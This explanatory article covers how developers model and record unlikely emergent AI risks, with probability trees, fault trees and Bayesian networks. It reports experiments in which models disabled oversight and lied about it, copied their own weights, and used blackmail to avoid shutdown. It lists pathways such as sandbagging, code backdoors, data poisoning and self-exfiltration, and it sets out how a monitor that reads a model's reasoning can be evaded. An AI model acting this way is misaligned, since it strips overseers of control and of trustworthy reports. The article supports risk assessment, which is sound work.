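# Unlikely emergent behaviour in large AI systems: how its risk is modelled, estimated and recorded

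## What emergent behaviour is, and why unlikely cases are written down

Large AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn their abilities from data rather than from rules people write. The company that trains a model chooses the data, the computing power and the objective used to score the model's output, but it has to test the model to find out what it can do and how it tends to act. Emergent behaviour is any behaviour nobody planned that appears in testing or later in use. Much of it is harmless or useful, but some could contribute to serious harm. Developers try to model and record these potentially harmful behaviours before a system goes into use, even when they think the harm is unlikely.

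### Capability, behaviour and propensity

An emergent capability is something a model can do that smaller or earlier models could not, and that nobody specifically trained for or predicted. The usual starting point is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have revealed it. A common illustration is translation from a few examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models score no better than guessing on such a task up to a certain size and well above guessing beyond it, though researchers dispute whether the jump is a real change in the model or a result of how the task is scored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, leaves size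 out of its definition and calls a capability emergent if it arises unexpectedly during training and is hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Surprise is the more useful test in risk work, because a developer who expected an ability had time to prepare for it.

Emergent behaviour is the wider term because it also covers unplanned tendencies and patterns of interaction between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Researchers call one unplanned tendency emergent misalignment. As *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes it, developers train a model further on a narrow task that looks benign, and the model becomes deceptive far outside that task.

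Misalignment means a model acting or reasoning in ways its developer and users would reject if they understood them. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the term to a specific computation in a given context rather than to a model as a whole. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomed this definition with some reservations. Under that definition, a model can be misaligned in one case in a thousand and aligned in the rest, so it makes sense to ask how often misalignment occurs.

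Propensity is how readily a model does something it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. One of its test questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A model that can calculate these averages perfectly may still take the certain $10, which is evidence that it is averse to risk. Propensities can also be emergent. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes unsafe ones as tendencies that nobody explicitly taught and that tend to appear unpredictably as models grow.

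### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within some stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad it would be if it did. For the severe end of the scale there is at least one legal marker. California's Senate Bill 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, summarise it. Expected harm combines the two quantities:

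expected harm = likelihood × severity

A software fault with a 50% chance of costing $100,000 this year has an expected harm of $50,000. A $1 billion disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year has an expected harm of $1 million, twenty times as much, even though it will almost certainly not happen.

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard could lead to harm, with a likelihood and a severity for each route. Jackson and colleagues divide the work into building scenarios, which map the causal routes, and estimating risk, which assigns numbers to them. They treat an AI system's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks themselves. For example, a system that can find holes in software causes harm only if someone directs it at a target or it acts on a tendency of its own, and in either case the target's defences must also fail. A high score on a hacking test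 therefore does not measure the probability of a damaging attack.

Each such route is called a pathway. The first pathway listed in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview is diffuse sandbagging, in which a model would do safety work less well than it could, spreading the underperformance thinly enough to escape notice.

### A rare behaviour and a rare catastrophe

"This behaviour is rare" and "a catastrophe from this behaviour is rare" are separate claims, and neither implies the other. The link between them is a conditional probability:

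P(catastrophe through the behaviour) = P(behaviour) × P(catastrophe, given the behaviour)

A behaviour that will most likely never appear can carry more risk than one that happens every day, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model evades a minor restriction in one session out of 10,000, and its developer serves a million sessions a day. The evasion then happens about a hundred times a day. If each occurrence has a one in 100 million chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk is about 0.04% a year. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a settled, hidden tendency to sabotage its developer's safety work, and a 50% chance of catastrophe within the year if it does. The risk from sabotage is then 0.5% for the year, more than ten times as high.

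Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download also lets outsiders train it further, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that assessors judge what capabilities, including emergent ones, a well-resourced outsider could extract that way.

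By 2026 researchers had seen weak forms of several of the behaviours they feared. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what the researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who had earlier reported models blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown, later reported simulated cases in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. These experiments show that models will do such things under some conditions, but they give little idea of how often models would do them in ordinary work.

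METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is harder to dismiss because METR, an independent evaluator, had access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

Developers still rated catastrophe as unlikely. Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings are consistent with the observations, which mainly affect the estimated probability of the behaviour, because a rating also depends on the behaviour's consequences. But a low rating now depends more on those consequences, which an experiment does not measure if it ends once the behaviour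 occurs.

### Why the ratings are low, and why critics object

The most general reason is that many conditions must coincide. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a system would have to use several advanced capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, while also having the wrong propensity and the opportunity. If five steps each have a 20% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. This figure holds only if success at one step doesn't change the odds of the next, and an agent that has already disabled its monitoring would probably find the remaining steps easier.

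Developers also argue from the record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Risk Report*, both from February 2026, rely partly on experience with prior models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. A clean record is evidence, but its weight depends on whether a fault would have been detected.

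The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In the original setting, an agent that sought the coin would have behaved exactly like one that sought the location, so researchers could not have told them apart there. Deliberate underperformance raises a similar problem, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, calls it inherently hard to detect. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it used to be.

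Another of the grounds Anthropic gives in its February reports is limited reliability on complex tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not dependably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But its evidence dates from before December 2025, and it estimated that the length of task agents could handle alone was doubling every seven months. The argument that models lack the necessary skill therefore has to be made again for each new model. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still judged capabilities insufficient for loss of control, though it noted growing evidence of the component abilities. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* for that judgement, so it adds no independent measurement.

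Critics think the ratings are too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The critics can cite *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. This is a reason to be less confident in a low rating, but it provides no basis for a specific higher one.

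### The case for recording unlikely harms

A developer that accepts its own low estimate of a risk still has reason to write the case down, most obviously because the severity of the harm can outweigh its low odds. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still published the analysis, along with an internal review and an external one by METR.

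Expected harm is a rough guide here. If the imagined harm is severe enough, any probability above zero will seem to justify any amount of worry, and "one in a million" may be little better than a guess for an event without precedent. Some harms are also judged by a different standard, which treats certain risks as intolerable however unlikely they are. Jackson and colleagues trace this standard to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. In either case, a rating of "low" is not enough, because readers need to see the reasoning behind it.

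Small risks also add up, even if a manager looking at them one at a time could reasonably dismiss each one. The chance that at least one of *n* independent risks occurs, each with probability *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With twenty risks of 0.5% each, the chance that none occurs is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. If 0.5% is a yearly figure and the years are independent too, the chance of at least one over five years is about 39%.

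Independence is a strong assumption, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models make a similar one with little justification. Twenty risks form 190 pairs, any of which might share a cause. In the extreme case, where one underlying flaw triggers all twenty harms or none, the chance of any harm falls to 0.5%, but all twenty would occur together. The expected number of harmful events is 0.1 whether the risks are independent or linked in this way. The sum also leaves out any risk that nobody thought to list. Google DeepMind's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* acknowledges that model testing could miss some risks because they depend too much on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

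A dated record, with a probability and the reasons for it, also shows what the developer believed before anything happened. Developers often discover unexpected propensities and capabilities only after deployment, according to *The Singapore Consensus* of 2025, and by then it is easy to believe that everyone had seen the problem coming, or that nobody could have. One bad outcome does not refute a 0.5% estimate, since events that unlikely should still happen occasionally. Two out of the twenty would be much stronger evidence against the estimates, because if they were right and the risks independent, the chance of two or more would be less than half of 1%.

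Writing a case down can help even before anyone has estimated its risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that building a risk model exposes assumptions and missing evidence, and identifies the steps on which a whole pathway depends. For example, a team that finds that every pathway to harm passes through one monitoring tool knows to focus its effort there.

Recording unlikely cases has drawbacks. Expert judgement takes time and money to collect, and Jackson and colleagues add that it typically needs a structured setting and an experienced facilitator. The people who can write a good entry are often the same people who could be running another test. Readers also have more to get through. In Anthropic's April 2026 update, the pathways start on page 46. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, already holds a large number of risks with many overlapping entries, and a developer that gave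 each of them equal space would make it hard to find the few that carry most of the expected harm. A sensible record therefore gives one line to a remote and minor fault and a full pathway to a remote and ruinous one.

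## Choosing which behaviours to assess

A developer can only record a behaviour that someone has thought of. Assessors try to think of such behaviours during the stage that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call risk identification. They look for sources of risk, the events that could follow, the existing controls and the consequences. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list even the possible misuses of their systems. Behaviours that no model has yet shown are even harder to list, because there are no incident reports to start from.

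### Naming concrete pathways

The most direct method is to pick an outcome that would make a catastrophe more likely and work out how a model could cause it. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview describes six pathways to such outcomes. The company's August 2026 report describes eight, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

| Pathway | What the model would do | April | August |
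|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do a great deal of safety research slightly worse than it could | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted undermining | Spoil a few well-chosen pieces of safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Code backdoors | Leave weaknesses in code for later models to use | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Tamper with the training data of its successors | Yes | Yes |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights to an outside server and operate there | Yes | Yes |
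| Rogue internal deployment | Keep an unmonitored copy of itself running inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Undermining other AI developers | Interfere with research at another well-resourced company | No | Yes |
| Undermining governments | Interfere with decisions in a major government | No | Yes |

The last two rows in the August list had already appeared in Anthropic's February report, which centred on Claude Opus 4.6 and included all eight pathways. Anthropic left them out in April because Mythos Preview was not on general release, so it judged the risk from outside use too small to consider. A list like this describes a model in a particular setting and has to be revised when the setting changes.

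The pathways are intermediate outcomes, not catastrophes in themselves. Anthropic chose them because it expects nearly all the relevant risk to pass through one of them, or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. This keeps the list short, because an assessor only has to consider the ways a model could escape monitoring, not every disaster an unmonitored model could cause.

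For each pathway, Anthropic then estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. Diffuse sandbagging involves simple actions, but a model would have to repeat them constantly to do much damage. Self-exfiltration would start with a few conspicuous actions and then require long, complex work to keep the operation going. The frequency affects what evidence is worth collecting, since constant misbehaviour should show up in ordinary use, while rare misbehaviour may never appear in testing.

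Entries also need boundaries, so that two assessors don't both count the same event or each leave it to the other. In the April update, for example, an unmonitored copy that runs for less than a few days counts as targeted undermining, not as a persistent rogue deployment.

Faults already observed in a model can suggest others to assess. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around a technical obstacle. Anthropic thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an extreme case of this behaviour would amount to one of its risk pathways, for example if a workaround left a permanent security weakness. This could happen even if the model did not have the goal of helping a future misaligned system.

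### Working through the system's capabilities and access

People who name pathways from memory tend to name the ones they have already heard about. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct for this with a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers trace sequences of failures and estimate the chance and severity of each. Those engineers can start from a diagram of components such as generators and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts this way, so the paper's version of the method starts from the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what it has the access and opportunity to do) and the areas of life it could affect.

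For example, a hypothetical coding agent works inside a hospital group. It can find faults in software, knows how medical records are organised, has permission to change the scheduling system, and could affect patients' health. One hazard that combines these is that the agent, told to shorten waiting lists, cancels appointments it predicts patients will miss. The assessor then changes one aspect at a time to find similar hazards. If the agent can also send messages, it might pressure patients into cancelling appointments themselves.

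Next, the assessor traces causes forwards from an aspect of the system to possible harms, and backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Working backwards from "patients miss urgent treatment" may reveal a path to harm that nobody found by starting from the agent's coding skill. The assessor then places each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind that placement.

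The drawback is that there are too many combinations for a team to assess each one carefully. Ten entries under each of the four headings give 10,000. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors sample the combinations, so a team can cover every heading and still miss an important hazard. There is at least a record of which combinations the team assessed.

### Asking how training could produce a tendency

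An assessor can also start from causes. Models first learn from a very large body of data, in pretraining, and then go through posttraining, which shapes their behaviour. Anthropic gives five ways in which this process could produce misalignment:

- Direct misalignment: training rewards the bad behaviour itself. A model that earns reward by writing code to fit the known tests may do the same for users.
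- Emergent misalignment: training rewards a narrow fault, which then spreads to other behaviour.
- Pretraining misalignment: the model picks up a behaviour in pretraining, and posttraining fails to suppress it. Anthropic believes that this is the root cause of the blackmail seen in Claude models.
- Proxy misalignment: each training example looks harmless, but the mixture is unbalanced. Too many examples of refusal, for instance, can teach a model to refuse reasonable requests.
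- Deceptive alignment: the model reasons in a misaligned way that nobody can detect, and deliberately produces harmless-looking output during training.

The company expects direct and emergent misalignment to leave signs in posttraining tasks or data. The other three may not, so finding them depends more on later tests and on monitoring the model in use.

Combining five causes with six pathways gives thirty pairs, some much more plausible than others. Anthropic sees no reason to expect pretraining or proxy misalignment to be strategic or consistent across contexts, so these two causes are unlikely to produce diffuse sandbagging, which takes constant effort. They are more plausible in pathways that need only a rare bad action, provided the unusual context that triggers the action also offers a chance to do real damage.

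Once assessors have named a tendency, they can search the training process for its causes. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview score training tasks from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. No task scored above 18, and staff reviewed every task that scored above 5 and found nothing concerning. The scoring failed on 0.3% of the tasks, which staff checked by hand. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of check is useful but points out that it assumes the tasks work as they appear to. If a task is accidentally impossible, a model may learn to get around the rules, and someone reading the task description could easily miss the incentive to do so.

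### Writing scenarios

Insurers already have to estimate losses from events that have never happened. In one exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the time, street corner and wind, and insurers calculate their likely losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to do something similar for AI. They worry about the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Doctors testing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. But analysts assessing advanced AI may not have thought of the harmful event at all.

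In the proposed process, one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including what caused each step and what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and cost, and decision-makers combine the results for many scenarios. As the teams repeat the cycle, they imagine events they had not previously considered, some of which may later be observed.

A standard insurance formula makes it easier to see what the unimagined events do to an estimate. Total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each event that occurs:

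X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events arrive at an average rate λ, and the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many events occur, the expected total is λ × t × the average loss. Suppose a company has four minor AI incidents a year at $1 million each, for an expected annual loss of $4 million. Its scenario writers describe a $10 billion disaster, and underwriters give it a one in 200 chance each year, which adds $50 million. An estimate based only on past incidents would miss more than 90% of the combined figure. Neither estimate includes losses from events that nobody has imagined, however large those losses may be.

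Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which should help, and they expect the process to reduce implausible fears as well as reveal neglected ones. But underwriters have no claims history for an unprecedented AI disaster, so the method is probably better for adding behaviours to the list than for reliably estimating their risk.

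### Whether a list can be complete

In its August report, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. It makes a similar case more cautiously in the April update. It calls its six pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance against the risks as a whole. It concedes that nobody deeply understands the full range of these risks, but claims that the vast majority of the relevant risk lies in the listed pathways and in others that share their risk factors and respond to similar safeguards.

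This argument works well for unlisted routes that resemble the listed ones, because a model with some other plan for sabotage might still have to hide its reasoning and get its code past review. The argument is weaker for harm that needs no concealed plan.

Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight listed pathways doesn't rule out others. He compares the problem to a held-out test set, which is a set of examples kept out of a model's training so that a good score can't come from memorisation. Anthropic knew its eight pathways when it worked out how to handle them, so its success against those eight is weak evidence that it could handle one it hadn't foreseen. One way to answer him would be to have outsiders write new pathways, keep them from the people who design the safeguards, and then test the safeguards against them.

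Mowshowitz also gives a reason to think the omissions matter. The August threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work, although in February Anthropic had counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Events at OpenAI led to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm in those events was incidental, including accidental corruption of the training process. A list built around deliberate sabotage could miss a similar accident, even if it damaged safety research as badly as sabotage would.

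The usual remedy is to add a branch for "any other route", so that the total includes more than the named cases. Anthropic's August report has a separate term for naturally emerging misalignment that causes harm outside the eight pathways, and the company rates this risk low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the justification unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend an ample buffer for unknown risks, but an assessor still has to decide its size.

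The probability assigned to the "other" branch, which covers pathways the model doesn't name, can make up most of the estimated risk. If the named pathways add up to a 0.2% risk, an "other" branch of 0.05% brings the total to 0.25%, while one of 1% brings it to 1.2%. Past surprises offer some guidance on what probability to assign, but there have been few of them, and minor incidents may not resemble catastrophic ones.

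Another approach estimates how many hazards have been missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams each list 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 are missing. If the teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Even a correct count doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the missing hazards, which could be 1% or most of it.

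Some risks are left out of assessments even though they are well known. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He uses "orphan risks" for those that lose their place in the frameworks companies choose for themselves. He argues that these frameworks favour risks that are measurable, severe, easy to audit and manageable without too great a competitive disadvantage.

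His main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI tracked it as one of four major risks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025, the company limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, it included a narrower version, "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select the "safety differential".

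OpenAI had a reasonable case for a severity threshold, since a framework for mass-casualty events can't also cover every lesser harm. But a threshold works poorly for damage that is spread over many people and hard to price. If a model had become skilled at manipulating people without its developers intending it, the 2025 framework would have had no category for tracking that ability.

### Signs of a bad list

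A list of behaviours is suspect if every entry resembles a past event, or if every entry requires a scheming model. Mowshowitz finds many of Anthropic's pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, though he adds that real villains have often behaved that way. Nobody can give a useful probability for an entry as vague as "the model behaves dangerously", because people could disagree afterwards about whether it had happened.

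Removing entries without explanation is also a bad sign. Anthropic's omission of two pathways in April is easy to defend because the company explained why and restored them in August. Assessors may also have chosen problems they already knew how to solve if every entry comes with a convincing safeguard.

Monitoring only for the behaviours on a list can hide the list's gaps. Anthropic's internal monitors look for anything that contributes to the eight pathways, and for broader signs such as deception and attempts to avoid oversight. Mowshowitz would add anything the monitor can't explain, since an odd event is worth checking even if it fits no known category.

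The clearest warning that a list of behaviours is incomplete is a change in the assessment caused by something not on the list. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating in August, even though cyber risk was not among the report's core threat models.

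## Building the probability tree

Once assessors have chosen a pathway, they split it into steps and estimate the probability of each one. They record these in a probability tree, a diagram in which each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it. Hardly anyone can directly estimate how likely a coding agent is to cause a ruinous loss of data. Assessors can more easily estimate separately whether the agent has a tendency to cause such a loss, whether it will get near important data and whether anything would stop it, partly because different people have evidence about each.

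Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. This was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The engineers broke an accident down into smaller failures that they could observe, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities to estimate how likely the whole accident was.

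### Event trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows its possible consequences. In a reactor, the initiating event might be a loss of coolant. The tree then splits at each safety system or operator action, with one branch for success and one for failure.

For an AI system, the tree can start from a tendency in the model. Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent and worries that it might destroy data without permission, for example by deleting a database that is blocking its task. The company estimates four probabilities for the first year, all invented here:

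1. The released model has the tendency: 0.10.
2. If it does, the tendency appears at least once where the agent can reach critical systems: 0.30.
3. If that happens, neither a person nor a safeguard stops the deletion: 0.20.
4. If the deletion goes ahead, the harm is large and irreversible, because the data matters and the backups fail too: 0.05.

The probability of the worst outcome is the product:

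0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

The same tree also gives the probabilities of less serious outcomes. Multiplying the first three branches gives a 0.6% chance that the agent deletes critical data at all, which is twenty times the chance of the catastrophe. A rating of "very unlikely" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which outcome it covers.

Each probability has to match the wording of its branch. The 0.20 covers a whole year, so it can't be taken directly from the share of individual attempts that a safeguard misses. If the safeguard misses 20% of attempts and the agent makes ten independent ones, the chance that at least one gets past it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

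### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers join the failures with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent failures A and B, the formulas are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

In the coding example, the harm at the top is the permanent loss of critical data. An AND gate sits below it, because the agent must delete the live data and the backups must also fail. Working backwards from the deletion, an engineer might notice a cause missing from the event tree. An agent with no tendency to overstep could still misread a legitimate instruction to clear out old files. An OR gate joins this cause to overstepping. If the chance of a destructive misreading is 0.4%, the chance of losing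 the live data rises from 0.6% to about 1%, and the chance of permanent loss rises from 0.03% to 0.05%.

Fault trees are useful even without numbers. Engineers use them to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. Here every cut set seems to contain two failures, a wrongful deletion and a backup failure, but if the agent's login also gives it access to the backups, it could destroy both copies in one session. The company can remove that access without first agreeing on how likely the agent is to misbehave.

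An event tree suits a team that has found a worrying behaviour and wants to know what could follow. A fault tree is better when the team knows which harm it wants to avoid but not all the ways it could happen. Many assessments need both, because an event tree that starts from one behaviour leaves out the other causes of the same harm.

### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

The safeguard in the coding example is a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks suspicious commands. The 0.20 comes from a test in which the monitor missed 20% of attempts. But the company's pre-release tests also relied on reading the agent's reasoning. A model that doesn't reveal the tendency in its reasoning can therefore pass those tests and then get past the monitor.

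Imagine 200 models that all have the tendency, of which 100 reveal it in their reasoning and 100 don't. The pre-release tests catch 75 of the models that reveal it and none of the others, so the company releases 125 models, including all 100 that hide the tendency. The monitor misses 20% of the 25 revealing models, which is 5, and 95% of the hiding ones, which is 95. It therefore fails for 100 of the 125 released models, or 80%. The third branch should be 0.80:

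0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.0012, or 0.12%

The risk is four times as high, even though the tendency is no more common and the monitor is no worse. The original 0.20 was measured correctly, but on the wrong group of models.

| Outcome in the first year | Monitor misses 20% | Shared weakness, monitor misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No tendency, or it never appears near critical systems | 97% | 97% |
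| Monitor stops the deletion | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Agent deletes data, but the harm is limited or reversible | 0.57% | 2.28% |
| Harm is large and irreversible | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The company would also be less likely to see a blocked attempt in the more dangerous case. A year with few or no blocked attempts could therefore reassure its staff when the monitor is actually missing more attempts.

A Bayesian network is designed for this kind of dependence. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Here, "the model hides the tendency" would have arrows to both "passes the tests" and "gets past the monitor". An event tree can represent the same dependence if the assessor uses the right conditional probabilities, but the network makes the common cause harder to overlook.

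Networks also show how new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose the monitor blocks one attempt. Of the 125 released models, it would have blocked 20 that reveal the tendency and 5 that hide it, so the chance that this model hides it falls from 80% to 20%. If the monitor's misses are otherwise independent, the chance that it misses the next attempt falls from 80% to 35%. The blocked attempt confirms that the tendency exists, but it also suggests that the monitor can detect it.

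The shared weakness also affects the choice of safeguard. In the simple tree, halving the probability of any branch halves the risk, so the company could reasonably pick the cheapest improvement. With the shared weakness, halving the monitor's miss rate for models that reveal the tendency only lowers the third branch from 0.80 to 0.78. It would be better to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, such as a delay before any permanent deletion.

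Bayesian networks require many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they don't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. For a small team with little data, a short event tree with one or two carefully chosen dependencies may be more reliable than a large network full of guesses.

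### Why AI systems fit the method less well

Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify most of the ways a system could fail before it does. It also relies on known failure rates for separate parts, which a language model doesn't have. Even a rate measured for the whole model may soon be out of date, because its developer may retrain it every few months.

A more serious difference is that an AI system can find routes to failure that nobody included in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues say that, to a traditional risk assessor, this would be like modelling a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself. For example, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may try another. The branches of a tree can therefore change in response to the safeguards on them. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that disguise their errors,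 which makes the failures harder to count.

These objections apply to some branches more than others. Backup systems, access permissions and approval delays are ordinary engineering, and the company in the coding example could test each of them thousands of times. The probability that the model has the tendency is much less certain. A sensible tree can use measured values for the backups and broad bands, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, for the model.

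### Replacing single numbers with ranges

An assessor who writes "0.10" for a tendency may mean anything from 0.03 to 0.30. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives the lowest and highest possible results but doesn't show how likely they are. Assessors estimate this with Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each branch, with values near the centre of the range more likely than those at the edges. It multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times.

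Suppose each branch in the original coding example has a 90% range from a third of its central value to three times that value, so a branch estimated at 0.20 could range from 0.07 to 0.60. Multiplying the four lowest values gives 0.0004%, and multiplying the four highest gives 2.4%. If the uncertainties are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, sampling produces a much narrower 90% range, from about 0.003% to 0.3%, because all four estimates would rarely be far too low, or far too high, at once.

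The median result is still 0.03%, but the average is about 0.07%. The average is higher because the true probability can be much further above an estimate than below it. Expected harm depends on the average, so a company that multiplies its four best guesses would underestimate the harm by more than half.

The narrower range is valid only if the uncertainties are independent. If all four estimates rest on the same optimistic assumption, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and in the extreme case the 90% range widens back to 0.0004% to 2.4%. A narrow range can therefore reflect the sampling method more than the quality of the evidence. An assessor can model the links between estimates, but Jackson and colleagues note that this can add more uncertain numbers. Sampling also can't correct for missing branches, because every run uses the same tree.

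### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known probability tree for AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith considers whether AI systems that seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funded work on AI risk.

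His argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
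|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power against human wishes than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
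| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit every premise. In May 2022, he said his estimate had risen above 10%. The update gave no new values for the six premises, so readers can't tell where he changed his mind. Raising just the two 40% premises to 57% would have been enough to double the product.

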